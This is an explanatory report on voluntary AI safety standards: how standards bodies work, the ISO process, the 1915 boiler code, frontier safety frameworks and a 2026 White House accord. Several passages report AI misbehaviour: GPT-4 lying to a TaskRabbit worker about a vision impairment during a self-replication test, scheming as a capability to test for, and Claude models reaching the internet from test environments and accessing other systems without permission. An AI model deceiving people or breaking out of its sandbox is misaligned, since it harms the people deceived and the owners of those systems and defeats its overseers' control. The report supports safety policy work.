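# Voluntary AI safety standards: the bodies that write them, how they are made, and who should lead the research behind them

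## What a voluntary standard is and how standards bodies are built

A voluntary standard is a document that sets out rules or guidelines for common and repeated use, which no law by itself requires anyone to follow. Engineers, companies and governments have written such documents for well over a century, covering screw threads, shipping containers, hospital equipment and the handling of confidential data. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are recent and cover terminology, risk management, unwanted bias and how companies organise their oversight of AI systems. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have also published their own safety policies and begun to issue joint guidance, much of which functions as a standard but isn't called one.

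### Definitions

The best-known definition of a standard comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary shared by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical and electronic engineering. Guide 2 defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. A standard's purpose is to achieve "the optimum degree of order in a given context".

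In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study based on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, Roberts and Ziosi adopt this definition and contrast it with a much wider one from the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli. Büthe and Mattli define a standard as any rule that an expert body sets for the quality or performance of a practice, procedure or product, whether it is binding in law or only in practice. Business consortia and open-source communities can write standards in this sense, but usually not in the Guide 2 sense, because no government or treaty organisation has recognised them.

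Roberts and Ziosi prefer the narrow definition because the wide one covers too many kinds of document to study at once. But the narrow definition excludes consortia, which are among the candidates for writing AI safety standards. This report therefore calls any organisation whose work includes writing standards a standards body, and keeps the term consensus body for those with formal rules on openness, balance, voting and appeals.

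Circular A-119, the White House budget office's instructions to federal agencies on the use of standards, defines a standard by what it contains (OMB, 2020). The definition includes definitions of terms, test methods, sampling procedures, dimensions, management practices and labels, but excludes institutional codes of ethics and professional standards of personal conduct. On that reading, a method for testing whether a model can help someone break into a computer could be a standard, but a company's statement of its values could not.

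### Kinds of standard

Some standards exist so that things fit together. A train built for one track gauge cannot run on another, so a railway company that departs from its neighbours' gauge mostly hurts itself. Companies therefore adopt such standards without much prompting. Roberts and Ziosi, following the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, call them interconnectivity standards. They count standard contracts among them, because a common form of agreement saves both sides from bargaining from scratch. In AI, the clearest examples are the licences under which open-source developers share models and datasets.

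Other standards limit harm to people outside the company, such as pollution. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. The company pays for the safeguard, but other people get most of the benefit, so a competitor that skips it saves money. Adoption therefore usually depends on pressure from regulators, the public or customers. In some industries, one very large buyer can apply that pressure by refusing to deal with uncertified suppliers. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this would work as well for AI, because developers sell general-purpose models into every sector and no single buyer has that much power over them.

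Laws create another kind of externality. When one jurisdiction's rules reach companies based elsewhere, a shared international standard can spare those companies from meeting several incompatible sets of requirements. Many international AI standards are meant both to do this and to limit harm. Very few are of the railway-gauge type, since one developer's model seldom has to work with another's. AI safety standards are therefore mainly the kind that companies have least reason to adopt unprompted.

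Standards also differ in what they require of the user. A process standard, or management standard, covers how an organisation works, such as who is responsible for a risk, how often staff review it and what records they keep. ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management systems, is one example. A performance standard, in OMB's definition, states the required result and leaves the method open. A prescriptive standard fixes the method, materials or design. OMB tells US agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible because they give companies more freedom, though it notes that many standards mix performance and prescriptive elements.

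Below all of these comes the technical specification, which for Roberts and Ziosi means a granular technical requirement such as a particular test. For a shipping container the standard itself can go down to this level, because dimensions and load limits are all a manufacturer needs. For advanced AI it cannot at present, they argue, since methods of testing change faster than the formal bodies can write. Suppose a process standard requires a developer to test each new model for the ability to assist a cyberattack. Someone still has to specify the tasks, the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and the score that counts as dangerous. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, publishes benchmarks that can fill part of such a gap. (ISO, confusingly, also uses "Technical Specification" as the title of a type of document, which its committees can publish while a subject is still under development.)

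Much of the argument is about details like these. Hennessy and Mügge observe in *European standardization in flux* that standards can have heavy political implications once a committee has to turn a concept such as system safety into something people can apply. When a committee sets a pass mark for a dangerous capability, it is choosing a technical figure and also deciding how much risk other people should bear.

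### The boiler code of 1915

The American boiler code is an early example of engineers turning their experience into a written safety standard. Steam boilers exploded often in the nineteenth century. In March 1905 one blew up in a shoe factory at Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts issued its own boiler rules in 1907, Ohio followed, and boiler makers saw that they might have to meet different requirements in every state. In 1911 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to draft a common code, which the society adopted in 1915 after hearing objections from boiler makers and users.

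Its central rule for the shell of a boiler was a short formula:

maximum working pressure = (TS × t × E) ÷ (R × FS)

TS is the tensile strength of the steel, t is the thickness of the plate, E is the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the strength of solid plate, and R is the inside radius. FS is the factor of safety, which was five for new boilers. For half-inch plate with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a joint 80 per cent as strong as the plate and a radius of 30 inches, the calculated bursting pressure is about 733 pounds per square inch. The code allowed a fifth of that, about 147.

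Most of the formula is mechanics, and laboratories could measure the strength of steel and joints. The safety factor of five, however, was a judgement, drawn from practice, about how much margin would cover corrosion, bad workmanship and whatever else the calculation missed. ASME lowered it in later editions as materials and inspection improved. An inspector needed only a ruler, the figures stamped on the plate and some arithmetic to check a boiler against the formula.

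### How standards bodies are built

ASME is a professional society, one of several types of body that write standards. The table compares the main types by who belongs, who pays, who decides, where an objector can appeal and what the body can enforce.

| Type | Who may join | Who pays | Who decides | Appeals | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International body with national members (ISO, IEC) | One national body per country | Mainly the national bodies, through dues | National bodies, one vote each | Up through the committees to the governing council | None over users of a standard |
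| Professional society (IEEE, ASME) | Individual experts; in some IEEE projects, organisations | Sales of standards, fees and dues | Committees or balloting groups that mix different interests | A panel or board inside the society | Control of the society's own marks and certificates |
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Anyone, as an individual | The Internet Society, meeting fees, sponsors | No formal vote; chairs judge "rough consensus" | The steering group, then the Internet Architecture Board | None |
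| Industry consortium (MLCommons) | Companies and other organisations that accept its terms | Mainly member companies | Members, under the consortium's own rules | Whatever those rules provide | Control of its name and published results |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Firms in the trade, often because the law requires it | Member firms | A board, often subject to a government agency's approval | Usually the government agency, then the courts | Inspection, fines, suspension, expulsion |

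ISO's members are countries. The British Standards Institution holds Britain's seat and runs "mirror committees", which match the international committees and settle a national position, according to AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*. A company that wants a say in an ISO standard has to go through a national committee like these. Several of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies with offices in many countries place experts on more than one national committee, so "one country, one vote" limits their influence less than it might seem to. The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that also writes standards, lets organisations join directly.

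National bodies can join each ISO or IEC committee as participating or observing members. Participating members must vote on every formal question and contribute to meetings, while observing members receive the documents and may comment. A participating member that misses two successive meetings and appoints no experts can be made an observer under the 2026 edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, the first single set of procedures the two organisations have shared. Dues from the national bodies cover most of the cost of the Geneva offices, but participants or their employers pay for travel and the experts' working time.

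Professional societies admit engineers as individuals. IEEE, the large society for electrical engineering and computing, works worldwide without formal authorisation from governments. It forms a separate balloting group for each draft. A draft needs ballots returned by at least three-quarters of the group and approval from three-quarters of those who vote for or against. ASME goes further towards enforcement than most bodies by reviewing boiler manufacturers and letting those that pass stamp its mark on their products.

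People often class the IETF, which writes the technical standards of the internet, with the industry consortia because it grew up outside the system of national bodies. Unlike most of them, it does not let companies join, and their employees take part as individuals on open mailing lists. ISO also tried to write internet standards but had little success because support went to newer organisations such as the IETF. Roberts and Ziosi caution against assuming that the same will happen with AI. Internet standards were interconnectivity standards, and companies needed them to have a working product at all, so they had reason to adopt them even from a body with no power to compel them.

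Consortia are groups of organisations, mostly companies, that write guidance under rules they choose themselves. They can start quickly and draw on staff who work with the technology every day. The Frontier Model Forum, a group of frontier AI developers, is one. Outsiders have only the rights that members grant them.

A self-regulatory organisation has stronger powers over its members than any of the others. FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers, can fine a firm or bar it from the business. These powers generally depend on a law that requires firms to join before they can trade and on a government agency that supervises the organisation. Without such a law, a firm could resign to avoid a ruling it disliked.

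### The tests of a consensus body

OMB gives five attributes that an organisation's process must have before US agencies treat its output as a "voluntary consensus standard":

- Openness: interested parties can take part on a non-discriminatory basis, and the procedures are transparent.
- Balance: a broad range of parties has meaningful involvement, and no single interest dominates the decisions.
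- Due process: the body publishes its procedures, gives adequate notice and enough time to review drafts, lets participants see one another's objections, and resolves conflicts impartially.
- Appeals: an impartial process exists for procedural complaints.
- Consensus: there is general agreement, though not necessarily unanimity, after fair consideration of comments and objections.

A body benefits from meeting the tests because agencies must normally use voluntary consensus standards rather than write their own. If no suitable one exists, they may use other standards, including those from consortia.

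The World Trade Organization uses a different list to decide whether a standard counts as international. ISO/IEC give its six principles as transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and the development dimension, which concerns the ability of developing countries to take part. Three of the six overlap heavily with OMB's list. Two others, effectiveness and coherence, concern the standard itself. Effectiveness is about whether the standard meets a real need, which it could fail to do even if the body that wrote it passed all five of OMB's tests. Coherence is about whether it duplicates or contradicts another standard.

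Balance is the hardest of the tests to define, and probably the most important for AI safety, because the people who know most about frontier models tend to work for the companies that sell them. OMB sets no numerical limit. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2021), which accredits standards developers in the United States, describes historical criteria under which no single category of interest may hold more than one-third of the seats on the group deciding a safety standard, or a majority of the seats for other standards. In a group of 24, AI developers could hold up to eight seats for a safety standard and up to twelve for a standard on file formats.

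Even so, balance depends on how a body defines its interest categories. If it counts cloud providers and model developers as separate interests, they can together take two-thirds of the seats. Contreras (2019), in *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations*, finds that criteria like balance and openness have no generally accepted definition and that bodies apply them differently.

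Writing standards does not by itself make a group of companies a consensus body under US law. The law gives standards developers some antitrust protection while they develop standards, and it defines them by the same attributes that OMB lists. Contreras (2019) describes a suit by NSS, a company that tested security software, against AMTSO, an association that wrote standards for testing anti-malware products. AMTSO argued, through the software company Symantec, one of its principal members, that it was a standards developer and so could not face "per se" liability, under which a court condemns certain agreements between competitors without weighing their effects. In June 2019 the Department of Justice intervened to say that the claims should go ahead because whether AMTSO qualified was an open question of fact. It based this partly on the complaint's account of who AMTSO's members were.

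### From proposal to publication at ISO

An ISO standard begins with a proposal, which may come from a national body, a committee, the management board or certain partner organisations. The Directives prescribe the steps after that, with a few shortcuts for uncontroversial texts.

1. Proposal. The committee's participating members vote, normally over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least four or five of them, depending on the size of the committee, must also name experts to do the work.
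2. Preparation. A working group drafts the text. Its members come from national nominations, but they act in a personal capacity and take no instructions from the country that named them.
3. Committee stage. National bodies receive the draft and have at least eight weeks to comment. The committee must respond to every comment, and further drafts follow until the chair finds consensus.
4. Enquiry. Every national body in the organisation may vote on the draft, including those that took no part in the committee. The vote lasts 12 weeks.
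5. Approval. If the enquiry led to technical changes, the final draft normally goes to a further vote of six weeks, after which no technical change is possible.
6. Publication, within about six weeks.

Consensus at the third step means general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The chair, with the committee's secretariat, decides whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but the Directives state that sustained opposition is not a veto. A participating member whose objection fails can appeal within eight weeks, on the ground that the committee broke the rules or that its action harms trade, safety, health or the environment. Only participating members can appeal, so a charity or a small company has to persuade its national body to do so.

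From the enquiry stage on, drafts are decided by counting votes rather than by judgement. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted.

For example, all 30 participating members of a committee and ten other national bodies might vote on a draft. If 21 of the members vote yes and nine vote no, 70 per cent are in favour, which meets the first condition. If eight of the other ten bodies vote yes and two vote no, 11 of the 40 votes are negative (27.5 per cent), and the draft fails the second condition. But if those two bodies had sent no technical comments with their negative votes, those votes would not count. Nine of the remaining 38 votes would be negative (23.7 per cent), and the draft would pass. The second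 condition therefore lets countries outside the committee help to stop a standard that most committee members want, as long as they give technical reasons.

ISO projects usually run for 18, 24 or 36 months from the date members approve the proposal. The office in Geneva automatically cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months, though a committee can obtain one extension of up to a year. The committee must review a first edition within five years of publication, and each later confirmation can last up to 12 years.

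ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems, took some 29 months from the start of its pre-draft stage to publication, though it is 31 pages long and adapts an existing standard on auditors. Frontier developers release several generations of models in that time. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) records that the joint committee on AI agreed at its meeting of October and November 2022 to put the proposal to a vote. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC 42006* (2024) dates the pre-draft stage from 27 January 2023 and the draft stage from 25 October of that year. The text passed its enquiry vote by 17 October 2024, according to a catalogue entry, Genorma's *ISO/IEC DIS 42006* (2024). iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC FDIS 42006* (2025) dates the final draft to 5 February 2025, and the standard was published on 7 July.

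### Who certifies, and who checks the certifier

Publishing a standard does not show that anyone follows it. Checking whether they do is called conformity assessment. OMB defines this as a direct or indirect demonstration that a product, process, system, person or body fulfils specified requirements, and includes testing, inspection, certification and a supplier's own declaration. The declaration is the cheapest method and gives outsiders the least assurance, because the company assesses itself. In certification, an independent organisation examines the evidence and issues a certificate.

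ISO writes standards and leaves certification to others. A company sets up its procedures to meet ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. A certification body, usually a commercial auditing firm, examines them and grants or refuses the certificate. An accreditation body, which in Britain is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, assesses whether the auditing firm is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies assess one another under international agreements.

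ISO/IEC 42006 belongs to the middle of this chain. It supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify any management system. ISO (2025) says it is needed because auditors of AI systems must have specialised knowledge. According to ISS's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), an accreditation body can use it as the criteria for judging a certifier. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, so for about a year and a half certifiers audited companies against it using only the general rules and a draft of the AI-specific ones.

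A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has a system for managing AI risks and that the system met the requirements when the auditor examined it. It does not show that any particular model is safe, and a company could hold one while its newest model failed a test that the standard does not mention. Certifying the model directly would come closer to what most people want to know. But the experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed thought that developers change their language models so often that a certificate might lose its value soon after it was issued, so certifying the organisation may be the better choice.

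## How research on AI risks becomes a practice, a standard and a company commitment

Research on AI risks usually reaches companies in steps. Someone finds that a model can do something dangerous, and researchers turn the finding into a test that others can repeat. A company adopts the test, competitors copy it, and somebody writes down what their versions have in common. Companies publicly promise to follow the practice. Eventually a standards body may write requirements that an auditor can check.

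The most developed example in frontier AI is testing models for dangerous capabilities and basing safeguards on the results. It has gone through all of these steps except the last, though in a different order. AI developers signed joint promises about capability testing when the methods were little more than a year old, whereas steam engineers had decades of shared practice before ASME wrote its boiler code.

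### From a finding to a repeatable test

ARC Evals, then a team at a small Californian nonprofit and now the independent organisation METR, ran some of the first of these capability evaluations. In early 2023 OpenAI let the team test GPT-4 before release. The team wanted to know whether the model could keep itself running without its developer by obtaining money and computing power and copying itself to new servers. It connected the model to a program that let GPT-4 run code and work through multi-step plans.

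In one exercise, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs, to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that the versions ARC Evals had examined were ineffective at replicating themselves.

The TaskRabbit story spread widely, but other laboratories could make little use of it. Later that year ARC Evals published something more useful, a set of twelve tasks ranging from finding a password in a computer's files to carrying out a targeted phishing attack. The group tested four simple agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and they completed only the easiest tasks.

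A task list turns a question about the world into a score, which depends on choices that were not part of the original finding. Suppose a model completes a task in 5 per cent of attempts. The chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 40 per cent for ten attempts and over 99 per cent for a hundred. Two laboratories could run the same task on the same model and reach opposite conclusions unless the method specifies the number of attempts, the tools, the prompts and the time allowed.

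Small specialist groups and the developers' own safety teams do most of this work, and the specialist groups depend on the developers for access. For example, ARC Evals could not retrain GPT-4 to bring out abilities that ordinary prompting might miss, and it did not test the exact version that OpenAI released.

### From a test to a company policy

A test result may not change what a company does unless someone has decided beforehand how the company should respond. Anthropic set out such decisions in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it developed with help from ARC Evals and published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, which were based on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

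Anthropic placed its models at the time at level 2. Level 3 was for models that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" compared with search engines or textbooks, and for models with limited ability to act on their own. Level 3 models would need stronger protection against theft and misuse. If Anthropic's safeguards fell behind its models, it would pause training until the safeguards caught up.

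Anthropic committed to testing its models whenever effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. A model might reach the dangerous level between two tests, so the company aimed for its tests to give warning while reaching that level would still take six times as much effective compute. The size of this buffer was a judgement, like the safety factor in the boiler code.

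OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, describes two parts these documents share. The company defines in advance which capabilities would make it too dangerous to continue without extra safeguards. It then commits to adding the safeguards if a model reaches those capabilities, or to halting scaling and deployment if the safeguards look insufficient. The most common general name for these documents is frontier safety framework.

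Such a policy attaches consequences to the test's result but leaves out much of what determines risk. Companies use capability as a proxy for risk, as Pistillo notes. The harm that follows from a capability depends on who can use the model, what else they can obtain and how well defenders have prepared. Several critics Pistillo cites wanted the policies to explain how a capability could lead to a catastrophe and to consider the settings in which people would use the model.

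A company can also rewrite its own policy. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, without needing anyone else's agreement. It said the shorter interval would have forced its staff into rushed, poorer work, and it may well have been right. An ISO committee that wanted to change a published requirement would have had to put the change to a vote.

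### From one company's policy to a joint promise

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Samsung, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu AI of China. Each agreed to assess the risks of its models, to define thresholds at which those risks would be unacceptable without adequate mitigation, and to apply the mitigations. Each also agreed to explain how it would do this in a framework published before the next summit, which met in Paris in February 2025.

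The text's firmest commitment is "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if a company cannot keep risks below its thresholds. Anthropic's earlier promise was only to pause temporarily, and it applied only to Anthropic.

Other passages are much looser. Each company sets its own thresholds and may base them on a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use it. No passage contains an equivalent of Anthropic's fourfold interval or sixfold buffer. Companies also promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their models, so a company could keep that promise by reporting that none did.

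Much of this looseness was needed to get 16 companies to sign. The governments brought in companies that had never published a safety policy, some of them far behind the frontier, and a single testing schedule would not have suited them all. Seventeen Chinese developers made similar promises later in 2024. According to Pistillo, they promised to define "realistic safety risk baselines", a phrase that does not specify how much risk a company would refuse to accept.

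### Writing down the common practice

Once several companies had policies, it became possible to ask how far they agreed. METR compares them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which it first published in August 2024 and has revised as more companies have released policies. The 2025 editions covered twelve companies. METR sorts what it found under nine headings:

- capability thresholds
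- security for model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run the model
- safeguards on deployed models
- conditions for halting deployment
- conditions for halting development
- full elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model during a test so as not to underestimate it
- the timing and frequency of tests
- accountability inside the company
- how the company will update the policy

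Most of the policies cover AI help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. They differ more than their similar headings suggest, because two companies can both have a capability threshold for biology and mean quite different things by it. METR is in an unusual position because its staff ran some of the first tests, helped to shape the first policy and now compare the policies that followed.

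The Frontier Model Forum writes guidance as well as making comparisons. According to its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*, the group's work on safety frameworks relies heavily on experts from inside and outside its member companies.

The Forum began by defining terms. In October 2023 it published *What is Red Teaming?*, on the practice of having people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It followed with *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* in July 2024, *Components of Safety Frameworks* in November and a "preliminary taxonomy" of pre-deployment tests in December. Three reports in the first half of 2025 covered thresholds, capability assessments and the classification of risks.

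The words "early" and "preliminary" in these titles suggest that the practice was not yet settled. The Forum's stated aims are more ambitious. It wants standardised evaluation protocols, reporting requirements, metrics for capability assessments and methods for testing whether safeguards work, all of which would be technical specifications.

A written description lets a newcomer adopt a practice without hiring people from the company that invented it. But a group that writes by consensus tends to settle on what all its members already accept, and outsiders see only what the group chooses to release.

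In August 2026 US officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House, and the meeting produced a new voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the government did not publish the rules and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about it. Developers without access to the rules cannot adopt them, and independent researchers cannot check whether the rules match the evidence.

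### What an auditor would need

None of these documents is yet precise enough to audit the way an inspector checks a boiler. Pistillo gives an example from OpenAI's 2023 framework, which referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a given model offered that. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a gap at the top of its scale because the company was still working out which capabilities would require level 4 safeguards.

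Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had recommended a stricter approach. It wanted companies to define thresholds by "specific, testable observations", so that observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one.

To rewrite "meaningfully improved assistance" in that way, a committee might require a trial in which one group of biology students plans a laboratory procedure with the model's help and another group has only the internet. If the internet group scored 40 out of 100 on average and the model group scored 52, the model would have added 12 points. The committee would still have to set the largest acceptable difference and the number of participants, and decide whether students are a fair stand-in for the people it is worried about.

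Pistillo proposes starting earlier, by standardising what companies test for. A dangerous capability requires smaller skills, which Pistillo calls precursory capabilities. One example is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers do not share. A model could hardly scheme without some understanding of what its overseers know, so a test for that understanding might give an early warning. With an agreed list of such skills, every company would test for the same things and outsiders could compare the results.

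Members of the Frontier Model Forum would first reach a preliminary consensus on the list. A national body or, preferably, ISO and IEC would then turn it into a formal standard that companies and lawmakers could cite.

Pistillo also wants companies to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A company would write one at set points in a model's development and strengthen its safeguards if the argument was weak.

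The proposal would remove some of the vagueness. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, and so knows the practical difficulties but also belongs to a field that would gain work from such a standard. The list would need constant revision, but an ISO project can take three years. When OpenAI wrote its 2023 framework, GPT-4 was its latest public model and the framework did not cover scheming. Within about a year, OpenAI had released o1 and testers were examining it for scheming.

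A more basic problem is that a model may not need to have a supposedly indispensable skill itself. It may be able to rely on a software tool or a human accomplice instead, and a test of the model alone would then understate the risk. Even if companies had a perfect list of skills to measure, someone would still have to decide what level of each skill is too high.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

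In 2026 developers made another joint promise, about how each company should supervise itself. President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the leaders of six companies: Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), OpenAI (its president, Greg Brockman) and xAI (Elon Musk). The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

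Some reports call the document the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", including the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, a story from the news agency ANI. The two titles refer to one document, since the date, the six companies and the four main provisions are the same. The ANI story also quotes a clause about models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The same words appear in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters story based on the copy that Trump posted online.

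The accord has four layers:

1. Internal controls. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team. Its job is to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
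3. An external auditor or evaluator. This independent organisation assesses whether the same controls work as intended.
4. A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

Banks and other large companies have long organized their financial controls in a similar way, with internal auditors, external auditors and a board audit committee. The accord is firmer than the Seoul text on outside scrutiny because it replaces "how, if at all" with an independent auditor for every signatory.

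It is less strict about danger, since none of the four layers includes a threshold or a condition under which a company must stop. The signatories instead declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". An auditor who asks whether controls operate as intended is checking only whether they do what the company designed them to do, so a company with weak controls could pass if they worked as planned.

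The clause about hacking is unusual because it came more or less directly from reported incidents. Before the signing, according to Mascellino, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The companies jointly promised to prevent such incidents before they had a shared test for the problem or a description of good practice, and they still have no agreed way to measure it.

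Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. In the text quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". They also agree to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices.

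Opinions differ on how much should follow the accord. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees a path towards a "self-regulation standard" but thinks important questions remain open.

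Government agencies have no part in the checking in the four layers. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may choose to give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks, but the agencies have no authority to block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

### The timetable

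Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that a White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October. On 3 December its officials met the companies and agreed on the first dates under the accord. The Reuters story on the meeting, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, lists SpaceX, the parent company of xAI, in place of xAI.

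Each company is to have an internal safety team and an outside evaluator by 31 December 2026, and internal controls and an independent review committee by 31 January 2027. LaCasse, who gives these dates in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. The news site Semafor, which broke the story, more accurately wrote of "official deadlines" for a "nonbinding accord", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

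The January date also applies to standards for the controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Companies therefore have to choose their auditors a month before they settle what the auditors will check. This order may be reasonable, because audits take time to arrange. But the companies that write the controls will also have chosen the people who judge them, and an auditor hired before the standards are settled may end up helping to decide what the audit covers.

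By the end of the year, the companies are due to publish a roadmap of technical controls for areas including cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to a short Chinese-language report, 中财网's *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (2026). If the roadmap leads to named tests and pass marks, it will bring the accord closer to an auditable standard than anything in the four layers does.

### Principles, commitments and standards

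The day after the task force set its dates, King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence at Buckingham Palace. They are named after the house in Scotland where he had gathered leading figures from the industry in September. The principles developed through confidential discussions organised by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs conferences on international affairs (*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). They are not British government policy, though people sometimes describe them as the United Kingdom's.

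The ten principles call for developers to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", a phrase LaCasse quotes, and for humans to remain in control. They also cover prudence, fairness and human dignity. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped develop the text, which the foundation says is not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

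Four of the companies behind the White House Accord thus backed both documents within ten weeks, but took on different obligations each time. A principle states a value and leaves each company to work out what that value requires. A commitment specifies an action and who will carry it out, ideally by a certain date. For example, anyone will be able to ask on 1 January 2027 whether Nvidia has hired an outside evaluator and expect a yes or a no, which they couldn't expect if they asked whether Nvidia had become honest by design.

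A standard has to describe an action in more detail than a principle or a commitment does, so that different people can carry it out and check it in the same way. For example, the principle of human control is that people should stay in charge of AI systems. A company might commit to giving a named team, by the end of January, the power to shut down any of its models. A standard could require the team to be able to stop a running model within five minutes, to rehearse the shutdown every three months on a system in actual use, and to keep records of each rehearsal for an auditor. Someone would have to justify the five-minute limit by finding out how much damage a model could do if stopping it took longer.

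## The case for frontier developers writing the standards

The companies that run frontier models are the obvious choice to work out a figure such as a five-minute shutdown limit, because they hold the records of earlier failures and their engineers would have to carry out the shutdown. Several of their leaders think the same reasoning applies to safety standards in general, though they disagree about how closely a government should supervise the work.

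### The developers' argument

A developer's staff work with a new model for weeks or months before the public can use it, so they are usually the first to notice a dangerous ability. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, made this case to a US House subcommittee in June (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). Meserole argued that policymakers need trusted channels through which companies can share what they know. The newest models' skill at breaking into computers had surprised many policymakers, although it followed a nearly two-year trend.

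But some of Meserole's evidence came from outside the large developers. In early 2025, security researchers forecast that the top score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60 per cent to 87 per cent by early 2026. The leading models began 2026 at around 80 per cent, and Anthropic's Mythos later reached 93 per cent.

Developers also run the systems that a standard would govern. A rule about monitoring, for example, has to fit the software that delivers a model's answers to millions of users, and outsiders seldom see that software. A committee that doesn't know how it works might require something impossible, or something easy that makes no one safer.

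When four developers set up the Forum in 2023, their main arguments were expertise and speed. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, promised to draw on the "technical and operational expertise" of the member companies. Anna Makanju of OpenAI said the Forum was "well-positioned to act quickly", whereas ISO committees have a reputation for being slow.

Large-scale testing is also expensive, because it requires computing power and specialists whom AI companies are competing to hire. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects most of the money to come from industry. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he argues that a testing body would otherwise struggle to attract the best people and pay for the computing.

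On this view, developers are also more likely to follow rules they helped to write, since they know the rules are workable and that their competitors have accepted them. Suppose a developer that tests for an extra month loses $50 million in delayed sales, plus $200 million from customers who move to a competitor that skips the testing. If all the leading developers test for the extra month, those customers have no such competitor to move to, and each developer loses only $50 million, which it may accept to avoid a disaster.

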